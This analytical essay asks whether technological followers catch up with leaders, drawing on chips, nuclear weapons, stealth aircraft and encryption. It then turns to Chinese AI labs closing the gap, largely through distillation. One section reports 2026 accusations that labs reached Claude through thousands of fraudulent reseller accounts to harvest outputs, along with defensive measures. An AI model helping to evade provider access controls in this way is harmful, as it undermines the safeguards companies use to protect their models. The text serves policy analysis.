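In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which improve productivity in many industries but take decades to do so. The country that benefits most is the one that spreads the technology most widely, which need not be the one that invents it. Ding is challenging the common view that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. He uses the example of Japan, whose victory in memory chips did not make it the world's leading economy, although many Americans in the 1980s expected it to.

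His explanation centres on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, universities and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to use a technology. A few brilliant inventors are not enough. He tests the argument on three industrial revolutions:

| Period | Usual emphasis | Ding's emphasis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, late 18th and early 19th centuries | Cotton and other fast-growing new industries | Iron machinery spreading across many trades, with skilled mechanics to adapt it | Britain became the leading economy |
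| United States and Germany, late 19th century | Germany's lead in chemicals | American machine tools and interchangeable parts, with many trained mechanical engineers | The United States overtook Britain |
| Japan and the United States, late 20th century | Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips | Wider American use of computers, with more software engineers | Japan did not overtake the United States |

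The Japanese case is the most useful of the three because the two explanations predict different outcomes for it. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have passed the United States in the 1990s.

Japan's property and stock markets also crashed around 1990, though, and its working-age population began to shrink a few years later. America in the 19th century had a huge internal market and cheap natural resources as well as good mechanical engineers. With only three main cases, it is hard to separate these causes from diffusion. Ding adds a statistical comparison of more recent computer use across countries, which supports the claim about engineers but can't show that diffusion decides which country becomes dominant.

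General-purpose technologies and important industries are also easier to identify in hindsight. A government deciding where to invest in 1975 would have found computers and memory chips equally promising, and each depends on the other.

A more practical objection is that spreading a technology requires access to it. American factories could adopt British inventions fairly freely, but a country that wants to put AI into all its factories today needs chips, which a rival can withhold. Dominating one industry might therefore give a country power over how fast others can spread a technology, which is the reasoning behind American export controls.

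Ding's argument also concerns economic power over decades, while people who worry about AI are often thinking of a military advantage within a few years. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to argue that the military effects of a general-purpose technology are also broad and slow to arrive. That is plausible for logistics or intelligence work, but less so for hacking, where a new model can be useful on its first day.

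Ding's thesis runs counter to some American fears about China. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) he argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so the usual rankings overstate its strength. Beijing's emphasis on cheap models for factories and public services looks like an attempt to fix this weakness. The United States, which ranked only 21st in the share of people using AI, might have more to learn from the thesis than China does.

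### What can be compared with frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles the memory-chip business in several ways. Its products replace one another quickly, everyone can see roughly what the next one should do, and each generation needs more capital than the last. Chinese laboratories have copied the leaders much faster than Soviet engineers did. A follower that can copy the leader in a few months stays a few months behind, which is only a nuisance in most uses of AI. If Suarez and Lanzolla are right, rapid change should also weaken the pioneers' position. So far customers have switched between models without much trouble, and even the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to new suppliers in about half a year.

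The comparison is much less encouraging for China on money and equipment. Japan overtook the United States while investing 50% more per dollar of sales. In 2026 the big American technology companies expect to spend more than seven times as much on infrastructure as their Chinese counterparts. Korea bought nearly all its equipment abroad, but China cannot buy the machines or chips it most needs. In this respect China is closer to the Soviet Union, although it sells to demanding customers worldwide, which the Soviet computer industry never did.

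Europe, by contrast, can buy what Korea bought and has more capital than Korea ever had, but no European government or company has committed that capital on the scale that Samsung's owners did. This lack of commitment matters more than the date of entry, which is consistent with Golder and Tellis's findings.

Other parts of the record apply poorly to AI. The failed pioneers in Golder and Tellis's data sold products such as detergent and video recorders, and no country's security depended on them. Market share is also a poor measure of capability, since the company with the best model might choose to sell it to very few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. And past late movers had years to act. Samsung took eight years to get from its first DRAM to first place, and AI may change beyond recognition in that time.

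AI differs most from memory chips in that AI models already write a good deal of the code for their successors, while a memory chip does little to help design the next one. If that accelerates the leaders' progress, a follower who always needs four months to copy them will stay four months behind, but those four months will contain more progress each year.

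## How late movers fared with weapons

In the best-known cases, countries that fell behind in a major weapon caught up, taking from nine months to more than thirty years. The leaders usually expected to stay ahead for longer than they did, and their lead gave them less power than one might expect over the rival that worried them most. Unlike late movers in memory chips, late movers in weapons could seldom buy the leaders' machines, so they had to spy, recruit foreign specialists or redo the work themselves.

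| Weapon | First to have it | Later arrivals | Lead over the first follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Just under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949; Britain, 1952; France, 1960; China, 1964 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955; Britain, 1957; China, 1967; France, 1968 | 9 months or 3 years |
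| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 (F-117) and 2005 (F-22) | China, 2017; Russia, 2020 | 34 or 12 years |

Two of the leads have two lengths because people disagree about what counts. The American hydrogen device of 1952 exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but at more than 70 tons it was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough for a bomber and about one twenty-fifth as powerful. Its timing shocked Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet Union did not test the two-stage design, which allows almost unlimited explosive power, until November 1955.

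### Battleships

Older battleships carried a few very large guns and many smaller ones. HMS *Dreadnought* had ten large guns and steam turbines, and it could outfight and outrun any other battleship. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, expected other navies to build similar ones soon and wanted Britain to be first. His critics objected that the new ship made Britain's big fleet of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's, so Germany could start again almost level with Britain.

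*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how the German navy knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept designing old-style ships until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support at home, and he obstructed German research on turbines. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years, because its civilian industry could do most of the work. Krupp's six-inch armour plate, for example, protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

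Britain was at peace while its early lead in dreadnoughts lasted, so it gained mainly by forcing Germany to spend money. The new ships were too big for the Kiel Canal, which Germany finished widening only weeks before the war. Britain also kept building, and in August 1914 it had about 29 modern capital ships to Germany's 17. Its larger fleet, more than any advantage in design, let it blockade Germany.

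A country could also get a dreadnought without being able to build one. Brazil bought one from a British yard and had it in service in January 1910, more than three years before France had one.

### What spies gave the Soviet Union

Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, saw reports from spies in Britain and later in America but could not tell his colleagues about them. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which summarises the work of the historian David Holloway, he presented the contents in seminars as his own promising ideas, and the physicists then did the research themselves. This was slower than copying but let him check the spies' information. The project had little uranium and few working particle accelerators during the war, as The New York Review of Books notes, and Soviet leaders felt no urgency about it.

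The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to order an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb on 20 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years and nine days later. It was a copy of the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. At least four Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). The most useful was probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who described the Nagasaki design in detail.

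Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any of its spies. Soviet physicists' own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb, worked at its first test in September 1951, which supports his estimate. If he is right, the spies saved about two years or a little more.

They could not supply plutonium. Making it takes a large reactor and many tons of uranium. The United States had nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1–2%. At those grades, a Soviet plant had to process 25 to 50 times as much ore to get the same amount of uranium. Problems with the plutonium reactor delayed the test by 18 months, according to the website Weapons and Warfare.

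The industrial stage went no faster in the Soviet Union than it had in the United States, even though the Soviets knew the design and were certain it would work. The United States started its first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb 957 days later. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December 1946 and tested a bomb 978 days later.

### Why the American forecasts were wrong

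In October 1946 the agency that became the CIA forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again about three weeks after it, three days before President Truman announced the test.

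Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the CIA's error mainly to underestimating Soviet uranium supplies. Analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which did not show the deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals. They also assumed that Western export restrictions on equipment were working.

The analysts received better evidence from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, who reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and this much could produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts rejected this evidence, which was correct, because they concluded that known ore reserves could not support a project of that size.

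Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, since the Soviet Union had spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb was possible. But the reactor dates suggest that the timetable was good. In the same June 1947 report, the analysts assumed as a worst case that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942. Counting forward at the American pace gave them January 1950. The Soviet reactor had started five months earlier than they assumed, which moves the estimate to August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. The analysts, however, treated January 1950 as "the absolute lower limit" and thought a much later date more likely.

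Of the roughly 80 formal estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States used its atomic lead against Japan at once but achieved little with it against the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but they conceded nothing at the London conference of September 1945. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

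The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounded. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and few aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe. The threat was also out of proportion to most disputes, since Soviet leaders did not expect Truman to destroy a city over the make-up of a government in Prague. Stalin had reason to look unimpressed, and in 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

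In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force a rival to change its behaviour. They found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Matthew Kroenig, in a study of crises between nuclear powers published the same year, found that the side with more warheads won more often. Both results can hold because few threats turn into a nuclear crisis.

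Someone who expects a lead in AI to be decisive could object that nine bombs are a poor test of a large advantage. The situation in 1950 is a somewhat better test. The United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five, but China still sent its army against American forces in Korea that autumn.

The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that one was coming. It did save money by letting the United States shrink its armed forces from 12 million people to under two million and still feel reasonably safe. The Soviet atomic test ended both the monopoly and that sense of safety. The National Security Archive describes the test as one of the causes of NSC 68, the April 1950 report that called for massive military spending.

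American leaders expected less of the hydrogen bomb than of the atomic bomb. Truman ordered its development in January 1950 largely because he thought the Soviet Union would build one anyway. The Eisenhower administration then used its nuclear lead much as Truman had, to get by with a smaller army. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues closed the gap mostly through their own work, since Fuchs had passed on only an early design that did not work.

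### Allies and later arrivals

Britain was an ally whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but it lost access to American atomic secrets in August 1946, when Congress barred sharing them with any foreign country. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, led the project, and Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, less than six years after the decision. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs again, evidently in part because Britain had shown it could build such weapons without American help.

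China had Soviet help with its nuclear weapons program until Moscow withdrew it in 1959 and 1960. American officials considered bombing China's nuclear plants before they could produce a weapon and sounded out the Soviet Union, but did not go ahead. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years and took France more than eight.

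### Horowitz on money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. According to this theory, a country's ability to adopt an innovation depends on whether it can pay for it and on how much its armed forces would have to change to use it.

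An innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits should spread fast and give the first mover only a brief advantage. One that is expensive but needs little reorganisation, such as nuclear weapons in Horowitz's account, should spread to rich states. A cheap innovation that demands new habits favours young organisations, which have no old habits to defend. When an innovation is expensive and also requires major reorganisation, few can follow and the leader's advantage lasts. Horowitz's example is aircraft carriers, because a navy needs the ships and has to learn to run an airfield at sea.

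Horowitz's example of a cheap but disruptive innovation is suicide bombing. He argues that older terrorist groups resisted it because their methods were already settled. It is the only one of his four cases in which money hardly matters, so it provides most of his evidence that organisation matters independently of money. Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, corrected problems in his research design and concluded that the case does not support his theory. In a later exchange in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, they argued that a group's size is a better sign of its flexibility than its age. Their criticism weakens the theory's evidence on organisation but does not affect the evidence from aircraft carriers.

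Nuclear weapons also fit the theory poorly. Pakistan and North Korea built them, while much richer Germany and Japan did not. Capacity indicates which states could build them, but some of those states did not want to.

Horowitz (2018) compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon, and in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* he too distinguishes making a breakthrough from adopting it.

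### Has copying become harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli think that late movers had an easier time a century ago, partly because weapons were simpler. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each extra part can interfere with the others, and the margins for error are tiny. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made one stealth aircraft visible to radar.

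An imitator needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and test facilities before it can use a stolen design. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning engineers have it from experience and cannot write it down, and no single engineer has more than a fraction of it. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, the code name for a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records and had lost most of the experienced staff. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

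Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is stealth aircraft. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. It began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. When it commissioned the plane in 2017, the engines were too weak and radar could pick up features at the sides and rear. Gilli and Gilli put the cost of a J-20 at $100–120 million, against $143 million for the American F-22, and call the saving 14–20%. Their own figures give 16–30%, which is still modest given how much China had stolen.

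Robert Farley, a political scientist, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the two cases are not alike. HMS *Dreadnought* combined existing technology, and Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly. He considers precision-guided bombs a fairer modern comparison, and China has mastered those. He also argues that the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons depends more on government decisions than on how hard they are to build. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that growing complexity matters more than the type of innovation.

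China's stealth fighter program has advanced quickly since 2019. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and 300 in service by mid-2025, with output rising from 20 a year to about 120. Its author, Justin Bronk, the British think tank's air power specialist, describes the current version as technologically mature. By mid-2026 China had probably received around 500, according to *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick 2026). The United States has 185 F-22s, its comparable stealth fighter. Chinese-made engines have replaced the Russian ones in the J-20, and China's best air-to-air missiles outrange their American equivalents.

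The F-22 comparison overstates China's position, because the United States stopped making that aircraft in 2011 and has since built far more F-35s. It stopped partly because it expected a long lead over China. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued for ending production, saying that China would have no comparable aircraft by 2020 and only a handful by 2025.

Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it was bound to fail, and its twenty years of expensive trial and error fit that argument well. Their article is much less useful for predicting what happens after a follower has made that investment. The American lead in stealth was valuable while it lasted, but the United States used it against other countries and never in a war with China. F-117s bombed Baghdad in 1991 without losing an aircraft, and stealth bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites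 in 2025.

### Encryption

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only versions with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Finding a 40-bit key by trying every possibility takes at most 2^40 attempts, about a trillion. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, takes up to 2^88 times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using computers he had access to at work.

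Export controls failed to keep strong encryption in America. Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 167 of which used strong encryption. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

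Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who wrote a history of the policy, think it succeeded in a narrower way. It kept strong encryption out of ordinary software for years, which greatly helped agencies that intercept messages. It also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of secure websites into using the old export-grade keys, which the sites still supported.

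Every copy of the encryption program PGP was complete and ran on a home computer, so the government had to stop every copy to control it. With a closed AI model, the government has to stop only one company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A frontier model is also harder to replace, because building one takes billions of dollars and a great many chips, while a few good programmers could write an encryption program from published mathematics.

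This power applies only to models that American companies run themselves. Foreign customers in the 1990s turned to other suppliers of encryption, and customers of closed models can switch to Chinese open-weight ones. Rivals can also distil a closed model by training their own on its outputs, whereas users of an encryption program could learn only what was already in the journals.

### The countries that are missing

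The table includes only followers that caught up, largely because historians write less about countries that tried and failed. Jacques Hymans counted successes and failures for nuclear weapons in *Botching the Bomb* (2012). All seven countries that started serious projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started after 1970 had succeeded by the time he wrote, taking about 17 years on average.

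A simple atomic bomb was no more complicated in 1990 than in 1945, so complexity cannot explain the slowdown. Hymans blames rulers who bullied and interfered with their scientists. Export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, probably contributed too. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China got the bomb in four to ten years, but that range would have been a poor prediction for most of the countries that tried later.

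Studies of military leads can also omit those that were kept secret. Britain read German codes throughout much of the Second World War and did not reveal this until 1974, so for three decades no study could have included one of the most valuable leads.

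## Routes and barriers to catching up in AI

Chinese laboratories train on roughly a tenth of the compute that American leaders use, yet stay only three to six months behind. They copy published ideas, train efficiently, hire good researchers and build on one another's open weights. They also train on the answers of American models. This practice, called distillation, probably helps them more than any other single method, but American officials and people who train models disagree about how much.

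### Ideas, people and open weights

Followers gain a good deal just from learning that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example from biology. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months. It scored about 80% on the field's standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

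SemiAnalysis sees a similar cycle in language models, in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others work out how. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. They took 4.8 or 6 months to match the first good agents, depending on which American model counts as the first. By then the leaders had released better models.

Copying helps leaders too, because they read the papers that Chinese laboratories publish. Epoch AI also doubts that followers can invent faster than leaders. A laboratory with few chips loses less if a risky training run fails, so it has more reason to try unusual, efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But a shortage of chips also slows invention, because laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. The biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

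The leading companies also have an advantage in hiring. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers leave for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move the opposite way.

Open weights help followers more. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, reports some Chinese researchers' view that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the other laboratories close much of the remaining gap through their own post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks this sharing could spread breakthroughs faster than Silicon Valley engineers do by swapping secrets with friends after work. American companies can use the same weights. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, mentions a Western model, Inkling, that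 drew lawfully on Moonshot's Kimi.

### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives "river" 70% and "stream" 25%, the student learns that "stream" is also a reasonable choice.

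Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders use a simpler method. They send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the text of the good ones. They can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work or to write practice tasks. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further.

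Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek's own researchers distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. It also saves the follower chips, because the teacher does its thinking on the American company's machines. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models himself, therefore calls distillation a shortcut to more compute in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

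### What the student still has to learn

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much of R1's performance they kept. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word, MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA tests advanced science.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
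| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of its teacher's mathematics score but less than half of its science score, probably because science questions require more stored knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

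A student model also needs a base model to start from. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason China is narrowing the gap and cites a 2023 Stanford experiment. The Stanford team spent $600 to get a model that followed instructions about as well as a much costlier one. Elbaum compares this with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama, but the team built its student on Llama, so producing the student required both sums.

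The gains from reinforcement learning are even harder to copy from another model, because a model learns from its own attempts and another model's are a poor substitute. But a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distillation helps reinforcement learning most by giving a model its first worked solutions in a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics. This help is optional, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions, although the process was less efficient.

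### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

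Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the team behind Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. Lambert considers the amount DeepSeek collected too small to have mattered.

The American government followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. The agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and called DeepSeek's well-known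 training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The dates in the agencies' advisory cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for later versions.

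The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. An American order shut Fable 5 down in June, so it was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert thinks the Fable 5 data probably had no effect on K3. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a laboratory can start collecting data within a day, so Moonshot could have used some late in K3's development, but this can hardly explain most of K3's ability.

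China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American developers of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*).

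The ministry is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. But the ministry's reply does not address the charge of fraudulent accounts. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Americans they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

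### A simple model of the lag

A simple calculation shows how far behind Chinese laboratories would be if they had no shortcuts. Effective compute is the compute a developer uses in training, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, that the follower always has 1/k of the leader's, and that capability depends on nothing else. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k times, so

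lag in years = ln k / ln r

With k = 7 and r = 10, the lag is about ten months. With r = 30, it is about seven.

Both values of r have some basis, since training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply that by two to six, giving an r of 10 to 30. The k of 7 is only an illustration, and the available estimates are higher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold.

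| Leader's advantage (k) | Lag if r = 10 | Lag if r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (illustration) | 10 months | 7 months |
| 11 (GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5) | 12.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 16 (Institute for Progress) | 14 months | 10 months |

Faster growth shortens the lag because the follower needs less time to multiply its compute by k. But the leader's compute also grows by a factor of k during the lag, so a shorter lag represents just as much progress. The leader's effective compute grows 21% a month at r = 10 and 33% a month at r = 30. A hospital four months behind on cyber defence would therefore be at greater risk if growth were faster.

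A falling lag is poor evidence that followers are gaining ground. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, this faster growth alone would almost halve the lag with k unchanged. It could also explain why open models caught up faster in the reasoning era than in the one before.

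### How much distillation explains

A four-month lag is what we would expect if k were about 2 (for r = 10) or 3 (for r = 30). If the follower's k is actually 11, its shortcuts together have the same effect as multiplying its compute by roughly 3.5 to 5. This estimate is too high to the extent that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks or American companies hold back finished models.

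Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation alone narrows a tenfold gap "several times", which would leave little for the other shortcuts to explain. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, partly because of distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves the lag. In the model, halving the lag reduces the compute gap k to its square root, here from 16 to 4, so the estimate amounts to a fourfold gain in compute.

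People who train models tend to give lower estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. Lambert does not consider it a crucial factor and expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese laboratories could pay experts to write worked solutions, as Western ones do, but distil because it is far cheaper. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people who know Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

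None of them is neutral, since the officials want support for tighter controls, and Zyphra and Lambert's team both train on other models' outputs. The effect of losing access would also vary by laboratory. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent start-ups most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

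In the model, if distillation doubles a follower's effective compute, ending it would add about two and a half to three and a half months to the lag. If distillation quadruples that compute, ending it would add five to seven months. The low end seems more likely for the newest models, because reinforcement learning now takes so much of the compute and followers have to do it themselves.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation on its own mostly helps a follower catch up, but a student model can overtake its teacher with further training. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, whose outputs had helped train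 it.

### Hidden reasoning and unreleased models

Soviet engineers could take apart a purchased IBM computer, but someone who distils a closed model sees only what its developer chooses to show. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, and Google later hid Gemini's. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train a student model on answers without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. The American agencies advise companies to go further and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

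Developers can also keep their best model to themselves. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, and SemiAnalysis estimates that at most about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Competitors cannot start distilling a model until its release, but its developer can use it for research in the meantime. Companies need revenue from their best models, which limits how long they can hold them back. Withholding the strongest model also gives limited protection, because it is often not the best one to distill from. Teams that build open models have had trouble distilling from the newest models, and some got better results from smaller models that anyone can download.

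Compute is harder to hide from rivals or borrow from them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic projects Huawei's output of computing power to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If China's overall compute disadvantage also doubled, the model's estimate of China's lag would grow by two and a half to three and a half months. Rented and smuggled chips make a full doubling less likely.

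### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that the leaders' models now help build their successors. Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but ran none of it fully on its own. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

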